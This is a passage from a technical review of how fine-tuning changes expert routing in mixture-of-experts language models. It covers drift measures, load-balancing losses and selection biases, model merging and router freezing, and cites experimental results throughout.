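| After a reshuffle | 1 and 3 | 2 and 4 | 25% | 0.50 | 0.33 |

The total variation distance is zero in both cases, although every token loses at least one of its experts.

Top-k overlap compares the sets of experts selected for each token before and after fine-tuning. If A and B are those sets, the overlap is |A ∩ B| / k, averaged over tokens and layers. Two unrelated random selections would overlap by k/E on average, where E is the number of routed experts, or about 9% for a model that selects 6 of 64. The measure ignores gate weights, so it misses drift that changes only the weights, and losing an expert that supplied half the mixture counts the same as losing one that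 supplied a twentieth. It also doesn't show whether the new expert does much the same job as the old one.

Jaccard similarity divides by all the experts in either selection, |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|, so it is lower than overlap for the same change. If a token's overlap is o, its Jaccard similarity is o / (2 − o). Zhu and colleagues warn that a value of 0.5 means about a third of the experts have changed, not half. Values from models with different k are not directly comparable. Sakthivel and colleagues calculate that one swapped expert lowers the similarity by 0.222 when k is 8 and by 0.286 when k is 6. They count swapped experts per token instead, which reversed the order of OLMoE and DeepSeek-V2-Lite in their comparison.

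A top-1 measure records only whether the highest-scoring expert has changed, so it misses changes among the lower-ranked experts. It can also show drift when the same experts are selected but the top one has swapped ranks with another.

KL divergence compares the router's full softmax output before fine-tuning, p, with its output afterwards, p′. It equals Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ / p′ᵢ) and picks up changes in the gate weights that the set-based measures ignore. But it is a poor indicator of whether the selected experts have changed. In the toy layer, if expert 2's score falls from 1.0 to 0.89 and expert 3's rises from 0.8 to 0.91, expert 3 replaces expert 2, but the divergence is only 0.002. If expert 1's score rises from 2.0 to 3.0 instead, the same two experts run as before, but the divergence is 0.11.

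Routing can drift without changing the KL divergence of the model's predictions. Reinforcement learning often relies on comparisons of this kind. *Router Drift Control* (2026) gives an example in which two routes differ in one expert, and the two alternatives have the same gate weight and happen to return the same output for that token. The predictions are identical, so the routes cannot be distinguished by comparing token probabilities, but training on the token would update a different expert in each case.

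Lee and colleagues also measure whether fine-tuning changes which experts the router selects together. For each layer, they draw a graph in which two experts are linked more strongly the more often the router selects both for the same token. They keep the strongest tenth of the links, divide the experts into communities with a standard algorithm, and compare the communities before and after fine-tuning. Their score, normalised mutual information, is 1 for identical groupings and close to 0 for unrelated ones. In the example, it would be 1 after the exchange, even though no token keeps either of its experts, and 0 after the reshuffle, even though every token keeps one of its two.

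The score is also hard to interpret in practice. After ordinary fine-tuning on mathematics, it was 0.58 for Moonlight, but it would have been 0.41 with a fifth of the links kept. Random graphs that preserved each expert's load scored only about 0.05 lower than the real ones, so most of the apparent similarity comes from the experts' loads and only a little from which experts the router combines.

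Of these measures, top-k overlap most directly shows whether a particular input still reaches the same experts, especially when compared with the overlap expected by chance. Load shares determine how much training each expert receives, so they are useful for a different purpose.

### How much routing changes in practice

*AME-TS* (Wang, Xue and colleagues, 2026) reports one of the few experiments that followed routing throughout fine-tuning, using models that forecast time series. The next table compares its result with those for language models and includes the compression result for scale. An average Jaccard similarity gives only an upper limit on the average overlap, because the relation between the two is curved.

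| Study | Change to the model | Inputs tested | Reported result | Selections unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues | Moonlight-16B-A3B fine-tuned on mathematics | Held-out mathematics | Top-k overlap 0.469 | 47% |
| Lee and colleagues | Moonlight-16B-A3B fine-tuned on code | Held-out code | Top-k overlap 0.482 | 48% |
| Wang and colleagues | Forecasting model fine-tuned on retail sales | Retail sales | Top-1 consistency about 0.40 | 40% (top expert only) |
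| Zhu and colleagues | Unlearning in Qwen3-30B-A3B, router trained | Data to be retained | Jaccard similarity 0.43 | At most 60% |
| Zhu and colleagues | Unlearning in Qwen3-30B-A3B, router frozen | Data to be retained | Jaccard similarity 0.57 | At most 73% |
| Sakthivel and colleagues | OLMoE rounded to 4 bits, no training | Exam-style questions | 0.53 of 8 experts swapped | 93% |

For the Moonlight figures, Lee and colleagues ran a fairly ordinary fine-tune on 20,000 examples from each domain, with five passes (782 updates) and a peak learning rate of 0.00001. They compared the routing of about 5,000 held-out tokens from the same domain before and after fine-tuning. On average, a token kept fewer than three of its six experts in each layer. The overlap was almost the same in three training runs. The comparison used only text from the training domain, so it did not measure how far the routing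 of unrelated text moved.

These runs also show that load shares can be a poor guide to drift in a real model. Adding a load-balancing loss lowered overlap on code from 0.482 to 0.391, but the total variation distance between the loads before and after fine-tuning was almost the same without the loss (0.315) as with it (0.317).

In the same study, a penalty that pulled the router's weights towards their pretrained values raised the overlap only from 0.469 to 0.480 on mathematics and from 0.482 to 0.486 on code. If the penalty did keep the weights close to those values, most of the drift must have come from changes in the hidden states. Measuring how far the weights moved in each run would strengthen the evidence.

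Zhu and colleagues tested the same point by freezing all the router's weights during unlearning, which trains a model to lose particular knowledge while keeping the rest. They targeted hazardous knowledge about cybersecurity. Their method pushes the hidden states of the unwanted material towards a random direction and holds those of other material near their original values. On the data that the model was supposed to retain, freezing the router raised the average Jaccard similarity from 0.43 to 0.57, where 1 would mean perfectly stable routing.

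With the router weights frozen, ΔW is zero, so all the remaining drift is W Δh. This drift replaced at least 2.2 of a token's eight experts per layer on average, compared with at least 3.2 when the router could train. This is the clearest evidence that routing can change even when the router weights do not. The two figures cannot be used to separate the sources of the original drift, because freezing the router leaves all the unlearning to other parameters, which may move the hidden states further. This kind of unlearning also disturbs hidden states on purpose, so an ordinary fine-tune with a frozen router could drift less.

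In a further test, Zhu and colleagues left the router unfrozen during unlearning, then recalculated its weights so that the new hidden states would reproduce the old scores as closely as possible. This raised the similarity to 0.99. Keeping the routing the same can therefore require changing the router's weights to compensate for changes in the hidden states, which is impossible if the router is frozen.

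In the forecasting study, Wang and colleagues fine-tuned models on daily sales data from Walmart and tracked the routing of 1,000 series over five runs with different learning rates. In a standard mixture-of-experts model, the share of top-ranked experts that matched the starting checkpoint fell from about 0.73 to 0.40. By the paper's definition, this share is 1 before training, so the reported fall presumably leaves out the earliest updates. By the end, about 60% of the top choices differed from those of the starting checkpoint.

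The same experiment suggests that pretraining affects how much a model drifts. The researchers had pretrained another version to associate certain experts with properties such as trend and seasonality. When they fine-tuned it without this guidance, its consistency fell only from about 0.90 to 0.84. Wider selection margins are one possible explanation for the difference. A forecasting model's tokens are short stretches of numbers, so the exact figures are a weak guide to language models.

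Drift can also build up over successive fine-tunes. In their eight-task experiment, Xie and colleagues reran the first task's test questions after training on each later task. The distribution of weight over the experts moved progressively further from what it had been just after the first task. Each layer used all of its added experts, with softmax weights, so the drift consisted entirely of changing gate weights. The experiment supports the idea that drift accumulates, but it cannot show how often a top-k router would have swapped experts.

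*Mechanistic Analysis of Catastrophic Forgetting in Large Language Models During Continual Fine-tuning* (Laitinen-Fredriksson Lundstrom-Imanov, 2026) is the widest survey of routing drift but also the least reliable. It measures drift as the Jensen–Shannon divergence of the router's probabilities, a symmetric variant of KL divergence, and reports values between 0.31 and 0.51 for nine large mixture-of-experts models, including DeepSeek-V4-Pro, after training on code, mathematics and medicine in turn. The maximum divergence is 0.69 with natural logarithms and 1 with logarithms to base 2, and the paper does not specify which it uses, so a value of 0.51 could be about three quarters of the maximum or about half. DeepSeek's recent routers also produce scores that do not add up to one, and the paper does not explain how it converted them to probabilities.

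The description of the experiments raises larger doubts. It does not specify the hardware, the number of training runs or the dataset size behind the drift figures, although fully fine-tuning a model with 1.6 trillion parameters is a major undertaking. Laitinen-Fredriksson Lundstrom-Imanov also reports putting ten closed models through the same three stages, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 High, without explaining how an outside researcher could train them. One table lists a coding score of 35.1% for Llama 4 Scout after training on mathematics, and another lists the same score after further training on medicine. The direction of the finding agrees with the better-documented studies, but the figures are not a sound basis for estimating how much large models drift.

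## Why balancing losses conflict with narrow data

During pretraining, a load-balancing loss or selection biases keep expert loads roughly even. An engineer who fine-tunes the model on one domain has to decide whether to keep balancing the loads. Doing so avoids some of the problems caused by uneven load, but on narrow data it also pushes tokens away from the experts that suit them best.

### What uneven load costs

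Huawei's *Pangu Ultra MoE* (2025) explains that when experts sit on different processors, the whole layer has to wait for the busiest processor. In the earlier 8-expert example, program code puts 40% of the load on each of two experts, which is 3.2 times the 12.5% each would get at equal load. If every expert has its own processor, the layer's expert computation takes about 3.2 times as long as at equal load.

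A crowded processor can also run out of memory, because during training it has to store intermediate results for every token its experts receive. In *MemFine*, Zhao, Shi and colleagues (2025) trained two shortened versions of DeepSeek-V3 on 32 graphics processors with 64 GB of memory each. In the 16-layer version, the model's parameters took 43.0 GB on each processor. Early in training, some of the later layers sent nearly all their tokens to a single processor. That processor's intermediate results could need another 22.9 GB, more than it had left, and the run failed.

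Some systems prevent this by capping the number of tokens an expert may process, usually at a fixed multiple of its equal share. Tokens above the cap skip that expert. With a cap of 1.5 times the equal share, each busy expert in the example could accept 18.75% of the load instead of 40%, so the layer would drop 42.5% of all assignments. Drop rates are much lower on ordinary pretraining text. With the same cap, the Pangu team measured about 6% in a 20-billion-parameter model and 8% in a 718-billion-parameter model. The cap still raised the smaller model's training loss by about 0.008 with 64 experts and 0.017 with 256. Falke and colleagues found that caps also keep experts from specialising, and that the harm from dropped tokens outweighed the benefit of specialisation.

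The remaining problem is that idle experts receive few updates. In pretraining this wastes parameters, but Teng, Li and Wen (2026) argue in *Distributionally Robust Mixture-of-Experts Training* that sending idle experts more tokens does not necessarily make them good at processing those tokens. A lack of updates is less clearly a problem in fine-tuning, since an idle expert has already learned from the pretraining text.

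Most of these problems come from dividing the experts among processors. A layer that sends each of T tokens to k experts makes kT assignments however it distributes them, so on a single processor that holds every expert, total computation and memory hardly depend on the loads. No other processor has to wait for a slower one, and there is little reason to limit how many tokens each expert receives. There is therefore almost no hardware reason to balance the experts in a small fine-tune that fits on one processor.

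Larger runs can deal with the hardware problem without changing the routing. Zhao and colleagues built a system that splits a layer's tokens into chunks and processes them one after another. It recalculates each chunk's intermediate results during back-propagation, so the processor never stores all of them at once. This cut the memory used by those results in the 16-layer model by 48%, to 11.9 GB, which allowed the model to train. The 8-layer model, which already fitted in memory, trained 4.4% faster than with the standard method.

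The Pangu team instead predicts which experts will be busy and moves experts between processors to even out the load. Suppose four processors hold two experts each. If the two experts that code uses most share a processor, that processor carries 80% of the load, or 3.2 times an equal share. Pairing each with a little-used expert lowers the maximum to 43.3%, or 1.7 times an equal share. Moving whole experts cannot lower it much further, because one expert alone carries 40%. The team reports that its processors went from 18.9% to 30.0% of their theoretical speed, but this gain also includes improvements to communication and memory. Both groups worked on pretraining. Narrow fine-tuning should be easier to plan for, because the same experts tend to stay busy throughout.

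### The balancing loss and its gradient

The usual load-balancing loss for one layer is

L_bal = a E Σ fᵢ Pᵢ

E is the number of routed experts, and fᵢ is expert i's load, the share of the batch's token assignments that it receives. Pᵢ is the softmax probability pᵢ that the router gives expert i, averaged over all T tokens in the batch, including tokens not routed to it. The coefficient a weights this loss relative to the prediction loss. Some papers define fᵢ as a share of tokens instead of assignments, which multiplies the loss by k.

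The formula needs both f and P. Top-k selection has no useful gradient, so neither does f, which counts the selections. P changes smoothly with the scores, so training can adjust the scores through P, while f determines which experts the adjustment favours.

If the average probabilities match the loads, the loss is aE Σ fᵢ², which has a minimum of a when all loads are equal. For the code in the 8-expert example, with a = 1, the loss is 8 × (2 × 0.40² + 6 × 0.033²), or about 2.61. If code used only its two main experts, equally, the loss would be 4.

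To see what training does about this, take one token and one of its router scores, zⱼ. Raising zⱼ raises pⱼ and lowers the token's other probabilities, since they add up to one. The derivative of pᵢ with respect to zⱼ is pⱼ(1 − pⱼ) if i is j, and −pᵢpⱼ otherwise. The token makes up 1/T of each average Pᵢ, and the loads count as constants, so

∂L_bal/∂zⱼ = (aE/T) pⱼ (fⱼ − Σ fᵢ pᵢ)

The sum on the right is the average load of the experts, weighted by the probability this token gives to each. Training lowers the scores of experts with loads above that average and raises the rest. For a code token whose probabilities equal the loads, the average is 0.327:

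| | Each of the two busy experts | Each of the other six |
|---|---|---|
| Load f and probability p | 0.400 | 0.033 |
| f minus the weighted average | +0.073 | −0.293 |
| Gradient of the score, times T, with a = 1 | +0.235 | −0.078 |
| Effect of training on the score | Falls | Rises |

The eight gradients sum to zero, so the loss in effect lowers the scores of the two experts that code uses and raises the scores of the six it rarely uses by the same total.

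The gradient of the balancing loss, unlike that of the prediction loss, does not depend on how well an expert processes the token. On a narrow dataset, the two gradients therefore often point in opposite directions for the busiest experts.

With a coefficient of 0.001, the balancing loss has a tiny gradient on each token, and the prediction loss usually outweighs it. But the balancing gradient lowers the router's scores for the same two experts on nearly every code token, while the prediction gradients vary from token to token and partly cancel out. A small coefficient can therefore still shift the routing over a long run.

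A larger coefficient can raise the prediction loss even on broad data. In pretraining, the Pangu team found that a coefficient of 0.01 kept loads closer to equal than 0.0001 did, but gave a higher prediction loss. A larger coefficient may also fail to balance the loads. In *ID Balancing*, Jin, Qiu and colleagues (2026) trained a model at an unusually high learning rate and raised the coefficient from 0.05 to 0.5. The prediction loss rose from about 2.01 to 2.45, and the busiest expert in an average layer ended up with more than 50 times its equal share.

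### Why a mixed batch tolerates specialised experts

In a batch that mixes the example's four domains equally, every expert's load is 12.5%. Each token's probabilities add up to one, so its weighted average is also 12.5%. The term in brackets is therefore zero, and the loss does not push any token toward different experts, even a code token that gives its two main experts 80% of the probability.

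If every batch contains a single domain, the pressure returns, even if the batches alternate between domains. In a batch of legal text, the loss raises the scores of the code experts, but only for legal tokens. Code tokens appear only in code batches, where the loss always pushes them away from the experts that code uses.

The amount of text each load count covers therefore affects how well the model predicts. The Pangu team compared several scopes, from a single sequence to all the sequences processed in parallel, and the widest tended to give the lowest prediction loss. Falke and colleagues confirmed the effect in a 9.6-billion-parameter model trained on two trillion tokens, with balancing over 4, 16 or 64 sequences. Expert use was equally even in all three cases, but prediction improved as the scope widened. It improved most on scientific papers and mathematics and less on general web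 text, which suggests that balancing over too little text mainly harms specialised knowledge.

Counting expert loads over more sequences doesn't solve the problem in narrow fine-tuning. A million code tokens are split among the experts in much the same proportions as ten thousand, so the loss stays near 2.61. A wider count helps only to the extent that the data contains different kinds of code that use different experts.

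Adding other text to the batch helps. If half the tokens are code and the other half come equally from the remaining three domains, the two code experts carry 21.7% of the load each and the other experts carry 9.4% each. The balancing loss falls from 2.61 to 1.18, close to its minimum of 1. Developers often mix in earlier training text, a practice known as replay, to stop the model forgetting what it knew. In a model with a balancing loss, replay also reduces the pressure on specialised experts.

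A broad dataset can produce the same conflict as a narrow one. Megatron-LM, a widely used training framework, by default computes the balancing loss over a micro-batch, the group of sequences that a processor handles at one time. The Pangu team notes that memory limits often reduce this to a single sequence in very large models. In fine-tuning, one sequence may be a single question-answer pair. The loss then pushes for even expert use within each pair, so having varied questions across the dataset does not reduce the conflict.

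### What selection biases do on narrow data

A selection bias avoids the balancing loss's gradient altogether. The layer picks the k experts with the highest sᵢ + bᵢ, where sᵢ is the expert's score after the sigmoid or softmax and bᵢ is its bias. After each batch, it updates the biases by a simple rule:

bᵢ ← bᵢ + u if the expert received less than an equal share, and bᵢ ← bᵢ − u if it received more

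*A Theoretical Framework for Auxiliary-Loss-Free Load Balancing of Sparse Mixture-of-Experts* (Han and Zhong, 2026) reports that DeepSeek used u = 0.001 in its original experiments and trained both V3 and V4 with the method.

The four-expert layer from earlier shows what happens if this rule keeps running on narrow data. Its router scores were 2.0, 1.0, 0.8 and −1.0, which the sigmoid turns into 0.88, 0.73, 0.69 and 0.27. Suppose the router gives every token in the dataset these scores, and they never change. At first, experts 1 and 2 receive every token, so their biases fall by 0.001 per update while those of experts 3 and 4 rise by the same amount. At the 21st update, expert 3 overtakes expert 2. Those two then alternate until expert 1's score plus bias has fallen to their level and it begins alternating with them. After about 370 updates, expert 4 also starts to receive tokens.

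By then the layer is sending some tokens to the expert with the lowest router score. Gate weights ignore the biases, so if expert 4 runs alongside expert 1, it supplies 0.27 / (0.27 + 0.88), or about 23%, of the mixture. Real tokens differ, and those with the smallest selection margins would switch experts first. But several hundred updates are enough for the biases to override large differences in score.

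Han and Zhong prove a more general version for fixed scores. When a bias update changes a token's experts, the token always moves towards experts with less load. With E experts and a small enough step, every load eventually comes within E − 1 assignments of an equal share and stays there. In their experiments, each batch had about 262,000 tokens and each token selected 6 of 64 experts, so an equal share was about 24,600 assignments and the guaranteed range is 63 either way. The required step may be much smaller than 0.001, and scores keep changing in a real run, so loads will be less even in practice. But the proof does not depend on what the tokens are about. On a dataset of pure code, the rule still pushes towards equal load, which it can only reach by sending code to experts that mainly serve other domains.

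The altered biases also stay in the model after fine-tuning. If training on code has lowered the biases of the two code experts, prose and legal tokens will select those experts less often too, even if the router's weights and the hidden states are unchanged. Restoring the old biases would undo this, but the experts would already have trained on the tokens assigned to them under the altered biases.

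Jin and colleagues, who work on Alibaba's Qwen models, measured the trade-off in continued pretraining. Their version of the rule makes larger corrections for larger load errors and adds another when an imbalance is getting worse. They compared their ordinary pretraining correction strength with one 1,000 times smaller and with frozen biases, which they say DeepSeek uses at this stage.

| Bias updates | Busiest expert's load, 8 of 256 selected | Busiest expert's load, 10 of 768 selected | Prediction loss |
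|---|---|---|---|
| Full strength | Not stated | Not stated | Highest |
| 1,000 times smaller | About 2 times an equal share | About 2.4 times | Within 0.001 of frozen |
| Frozen | 3.2 to 3.5 times | 7 to 8 times | Close to the best |

The loads are averages over layers. Small corrections removed most of the imbalance at almost no cost in prediction, while full-strength corrections did harm.

The result may not carry over to a short fine-tune. In the 8-expert example, Jin and colleagues' full-strength rule would lower a busy expert's bias by at least 0.013 per update, 13 times DeepSeek's fixed step, so it is a harsher test than leaving DeepSeek's rule on. At the reduced strength, the bias would be nearly frozen, changing by about 0.000013 per update, or 0.01 after 800 updates. A rule weak enough to avoid harm may therefore be too slow to even out the loads before a short fine-tune ends.

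Pretraining comparisons conflict on whether selection biases are otherwise less harmful than a balancing loss. In Han and Zhong's experiments with one-billion-parameter models, DeepSeek's selection-bias rule gave a validation loss of 3.65, compared with 3.69 for a balancing loss. Teng and colleagues found the reverse in a 10.3-billion-parameter model, which averaged 64.3% on seven benchmarks with selection biases and 66.3% with a balancing loss. Falke and colleagues found little difference when both methods balanced load over the same amount of text, so differences in that amount may explain some of the disagreement.

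### Fine-tuning with and without a balancing loss

Lee and colleagues tested whether to put the balancing loss back during fine-tuning. Their main runs used the 20,000 mathematics or coding examples mentioned earlier, which an automatic scoring rule had picked from a larger collection of model-written answers. The answers did not include reasoning. One set of runs used only the prediction loss, and another added a balancing loss with a coefficient of 0.001.

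They tested each model on nine benchmarks: three in mathematics, three in coding and three in general knowledge and reasoning. The in-domain score in the table covers only the three benchmarks that match the training data, and the overall score covers all nine. The figures for Moonlight and Qwen3 are averages of three training runs.

| Model and training data | Score | No balancing loss | Balancing loss | Difference |
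|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moonlight, 20,000 mathematics examples | In-domain | 29.44 | 31.91 | +2.47 |
| Moonlight, 20,000 mathematics examples | Overall | 20.25 | 20.61 | +0.36 |
| Moonlight, 20,000 coding examples | In-domain | 28.34 | 30.73 | +2.39 |
| Moonlight, 20,000 coding examples | Overall | 33.34 | 33.95 | +0.61 |
| Moonlight, about 94,000 mathematics examples | Overall | 40.44 | 31.20 | −9.24 |
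| Qwen3-30B-A3B, 20,000 mathematics examples | Overall | 56.96 | 54.94 | −2.02 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, 20,000 coding examples | Overall | 64.10 | 62.97 | −1.13 |

On the small datasets, the balancing loss improved Moonlight's in-domain scores by about two and a half points. This gain is much larger than the variation between mathematics runs, though the coding runs varied more. Scores outside the training domain fell slightly, so the overall gain was under one point. These results suggest that balancing does not always harm a narrow fine-tune. The paper argues against balancing mainly because, in a different comparison, it did much worse than keeping the router close to its pretrained state.

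The larger mathematics dataset gave the opposite result by a wide margin. It came from a different source, and the researchers did not test why the effect reversed. One possible reason is longer training. Five passes through 94,000 examples take about 3,700 updates, compared with 782 for the smaller sets, so the balancing loss pushed the model towards equal load for nearly five times as many updates. The model still learned with balancing, and its overall score was about ten points higher than after training on the smaller mathematics set, but without the balancing loss the gain was twenty points.

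For Qwen3, balancing lowered the scores on both datasets. The difference was larger for mathematics but less certain, because the scores of the balanced runs varied by almost as much. The coding runs were more consistent.

Lee and colleagues also ran DeepSeek-V2-Lite once in each condition, on a wider set of twelve benchmarks. Balancing raised its average from 14.2 to 15.1 on mathematics and lowered it from 21.5 to 21.2 on code. Their earlier measurements had shown unusually even average loads in this model. A balancing loss changes routing little when loads are already even, which may be why it made so little difference here.

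The Moonlight results are harder to interpret because Moonlight has selection biases, and the paper does not specify whether their updates continued in these runs. It specifies only that the researchers switched the updates off when they tested their own method. If the updates did continue, the runs without a balancing loss still had a correction towards equal load, so the comparison was between one form of balancing and two. The Qwen3 results avoid this problem because Qwen3 has no selection biases.

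The scope of the balancing loss may also have mattered. Each micro-batch contained a single example, so if the loss was computed per micro-batch, as is usual, it penalized uneven load within each answer. Computing it over the whole batch of 128 examples might have done less damage, although all of them would still have been mathematics or code.

The balancing loss also increased Moonlight's routing drift. On the small datasets, however, the model scored slightly higher overall with the loss than without it, so more drift did not always mean a worse result.

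The z-loss, another loss from pretraining, did worse. It penalises large router scores to keep training stable and has no direct connection with load. After training on mathematics, Moonlight averaged 16.3 on the twelve benchmarks with the z-loss and 18.5 without any extra loss. After training on code, the averages were 30.1 with the z-loss and 36.8 without any extra loss. These were single runs from a separate series, so the size of the gap is uncertain, but they are a further reason not to carry pretraining losses over into fine-tuning by habit.

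The balancing loss produced overall gains of less than one point in some runs and a drop of more than nine points in one. An engineer with no hardware reason to balance has more to lose than to gain by leaving it on, at least until someone finds the cause of that drop.

### When balancing stays on for billions of tokens

Results from much longer training are more favourable to balancing. In *Continual Pre-training of MoEs*, Thérien, Joseph and colleagues (2025) trained two-billion-parameter models on 400 billion tokens of English web text. They then continued on 200 billion tokens of either German or code, with balancing on throughout. Their best design had one shared expert and selected 3 of 31 routed experts.

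When the data switched to German without any replay, the loads in the model with a balancing loss became sharply uneven. They recovered within 500 updates. Models that used Sinkhorn balancing, an algorithm that works out a nearly even assignment for each batch, had hardly any disruption but settled at less even loads. After the full German run, with 40% of each batch replayed from the English text, the busiest expert in a typical layer took 4.2% of the load on German. An equal share is 3.2%. (The paper defines this measure as a share of tokens, but values this low are possible only for a share of assignments.)

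Balancing did not prevent good results. The model that continued training on German had the same average validation loss, 1.895, as one trained from scratch on both datasets together, and its scores on the English and German benchmarks were within half a point of that model's. Continuing from the existing model took a third as much training.

This is limited support for balancing, because the study included no models trained without it. The study shows that a model can learn a new domain well with balancing on, but one trained without it might have done as well or better. The data was also much broader than a typical fine-tuning set. German web text covers almost every subject, and the replayed English reduced the imbalance further.

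The amount of training probably matters most. Each update processed about 2.1 million tokens, so 500 updates cover roughly a billion. The 20,000-example runs by Lee and colleagues processed at most 820 million tokens across all five passes. Over 200 billion tokens, experts that initially handle German poorly have time to improve, so sending them German can eventually help the model. In a short fine-tune, sending tokens to unsuitable experts would hurt performance, and training might end before those experts had caught up.

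The run without replay also shows that balanced loads do not prevent a model from forgetting. Its loss on English rose by 1.06, compared with 0.04 when 40% of the batch was replayed text. Its loads on English stayed almost as balanced as before in every layer but the first, so Thérien and colleagues could not have detected the forgetting from the loads.

### What training toolkits do

Lee and colleagues describe a general move away from balancing after pretraining. They report that NVIDIA's Megatron-Bridge offers settings that use no balancing or replace the balancing loss with selection biases, and that Unsloth, a fine-tuning library, does not train the router. They describe these defaults as widely adopted, but the fact that Megatron-Bridge offers an option does not show that most of its users choose it.

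Settings inherited from pretraining code can leave some balancing on unintentionally. Setting the balancing loss coefficient to zero does not stop the selection biases from updating, since they follow a separate rule, and freezing the biases does not remove the loss. A fine-tune without any balancing needs both changes.

The balancing loss still affects training when the router's weights are frozen, because its gradient reaches the hidden states. Training can then reduce this loss by changing the hidden states so that the frozen router spreads tokens more evenly.

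## Does changed routing do harm, and does holding the router in place help?

Fine-tuning can change more than half of the experts a token is routed to, but this does harm only if the new experts process the token less well. The effect of routing is hard to isolate in a fine-tuned model because its attention parameters and experts have changed too. Experiments that change the routing but keep the weights fixed give clearer evidence.

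### Changing the routes and nothing else

When Sakthivel and colleagues rounded OLMoE's weights to 4 bits, an average of about 0.5 of the eight experts selected for each token in each layer changed, and the model's loss rose. To measure how much of the rise in loss came from routing, they recorded which experts the rounded model selected on about 120,000 tokens of exam-style prompts, then forced the original model to use those experts on the same text.

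The rounded model's loss was 0.0866 higher than the original's. With the original weights and the rounded model's routes, the loss rose by only 0.0023, or 2.7% of that increase. As a check, replaying the original model's own routes in the same way gave exactly the original loss.

Most swaps replaced the eighth-ranked expert with the ninth, and Sakthivel and colleagues conclude that two experts so close in the ranking do nearly the same job. On this evidence, drift was mostly a symptom of the damage to the weights. Rounding errors worsen the predictions and also shift the router scores, so drift and loss rose together across 16 rounding settings (correlation 0.91), even though drift caused little of the increase in loss. Leaving the routers at full precision cut drift by a fifth, but the increase in loss grew from 0.087 to 0.098.

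The replay test covered only OLMoE, where only about 7% of the selections had changed. In the fine-tuned Moonlight, tokens lost more than three of their six experts per layer on average, so the changes cannot have been limited to the lowest-ranked experts.

Teng and colleagues tested a much larger change in a small model with 32 experts per layer. They replaced each token's highest-scoring experts with ones from the middle of the ranking. The loss rose from 3.19 to 7.25, which is equivalent to going from guessing among about 24 equally likely tokens to guessing among about 1,400. The experts in a layer are therefore not all interchangeable, although neighbours in the ranking may be nearly so.

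Yoon, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Experts Misrouted?*, studied changes between these extremes one token at a time. They used solutions to hard mathematics problems in which Qwen3-30B-A3B had reached the right answer. For each token, they drew 32 alternative sets of eight experts by adding random noise to the scores of the 32 highest-ranked experts in the final layer. They then measured the probability the model gave to the solution's next token under each set.

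| Average probability across the alternatives | Share of tokens | Probability with the usual experts | Probability with the best of the 33 sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 90% | 78.7% | 99.6% | 99.8% |
| 50% to 90% | 14.3% | 77.9% | 88.9% |
| 50% or less | 6.9% | 40.2% | 60.6% |

The choice of experts in this layer made almost no difference for nearly four in five tokens. It made a large difference for the least certain tokens, where the usual set was the best of the 33 only 0.8% of the time, compared with 3% for a set picked at random.

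The usual set gave about the same probability as the average alternative, so this result does not mean that the router does worse than chance. The best of 32 varied draws will nearly always beat a typical one, and picking it requires knowing the next token, which the router does not know. The paper acknowledges that some of these tokens may have been lucky samples, in which case the measured gap overstates how much better routing could help.

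The gap on uncertain tokens was smaller in the first layer (11 percentage points) and a middle layer (13 points) than in the final layer (20 points). In the final layers of gpt-oss-20b, DeepSeek-V2-Lite and OLMoE, the gap ranged from 12 to 25 points.

These results are consistent with the rounding study, where swapping experts had little effect on average loss. If a new set of experts helps some uncertain predictions and hurts others, the average loss can stay almost the same while individual predictions change a good deal. That matters in a long chain of reasoning, where one wrong token can make the final answer wrong.

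### When merging breaks the routing

Model merging combines two fine-tuned models by arithmetic on their weights, without further training. It can change routing even when both models route well. Suppose a layer selects the highest-scoring of three experts, and one model gives them scores of 3, 2 and 0 while the other gives 0, 2 and 3. Averaging the scores gives 1.5, 2 and 1.5, so the merged router selects expert 2, which neither original model selects.

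*When Model Merging Breaks Routing* (Huang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) merged an OLMoE model fine-tuned on mathematics with one fine-tuned on code. It reports that 50.11% of expert selections differed from those of the source models, with an average of 8.02 mismatched decisions per token. Since 8.02 is 50.11% of OLMoE's 16 layers, the paper seems to count layers where the selection differed, rather than individual experts. If one changed expert out of the eight chosen in a layer counts as a mismatch, as few as 6% of the individual experts may have changed.

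To test whether the routing mattered, they exchanged routers between models. Giving a source model the merged router lowered its scores, and giving the merged model a source router recovered much of the lost performance. This is stronger evidence of harm than the mismatch count, but merging had also changed the experts and hidden states, so a source router did not exactly restore the original routes.

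They also developed a repair that recalculates the merged router's weights so that its output matches each source router on that model's own kind of text. They measure the mismatch by KL divergence, which for small changes δ in the scores is approximately

KL ≈ ½ [Σ pᵢ δᵢ² − (Σ pᵢ δᵢ)²]

This is half the variance of the score changes, weighted by the source router's probabilities p. Raising every score equally adds nothing to it, and changing the scores of experts with tiny probabilities adds little.

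The repair improved all six merging methods tested, but never by more than a point. The two specialists averaged 40.1, each tested in its own field. The best merged model scored 38.1 before the repair and 39.0 after it, which closed almost half of the gap. Simple averaging of the weights scored 34.4 before and 34.9 after, so most of its gap remained. Either much of the damage had other causes, or the repair restored only part of the routing.

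Before any repair, the best merged model matched the mathematics specialist (both scored 43.4) and lost performance only in code, so changed routing evidently harms some tasks more than others.

None of these studies replays the base model's routes through the fine-tuned weights, which would be the most direct test for an ordinary fine-tune. Sakthivel and colleagues ran the equivalent test for rounding.

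### Freezing the router

The simplest way to hold the router in place is to leave its weights out of training, which is the default in the Unsloth library. Routing still drifts as the hidden states change, and the router can no longer learn which experts suit the new data.

The best results with a frozen router come from methods that also freeze many other parameters, such as ESFT, which trains only the experts a task uses most. *Dynamic Expert Specialization* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reproduces the original ESFT study's figures for DeepSeek-V2-Lite, which averaged 62.4 on general benchmarks before fine-tuning. Full fine-tuning on one domain at a time lowered this average to 58.8, while the two versions of ESFT lowered it only to 60.6 and 61.5. These comparisons do not show how much of the benefit came from the frozen router, since ESFT also froze the attention parameters and most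 of the experts.

Yoon and colleagues provide some evidence that freezing the router gives up a possible improvement. They did the opposite of ESFT and trained only the final layer's router, which contains less than 0.001% of the model's parameters. For each uncertain token in about 2,000 correct solutions, they sampled other sets of experts. If one of these sets gave the next token a higher probability than the current set did, training raised the router's preference for that set. Both Qwen3-30B-A3B and gpt-oss-20b became slightly more likely to solve a competition problem at least once in repeated attempts. Ordinary fine-tuning doesn't compare alternative sets of experts in this way, so it might not produce the same improvement.

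A compromise is to let the router adapt for a while and then freeze it. Li and colleagues did this when they trained DeepSeek-V2-Lite on six domains at once. They replaced each linear router with a small two-layer network and trained it on a changing mixture of losses:

L_router = (1 − α) L_KL + α L_pred

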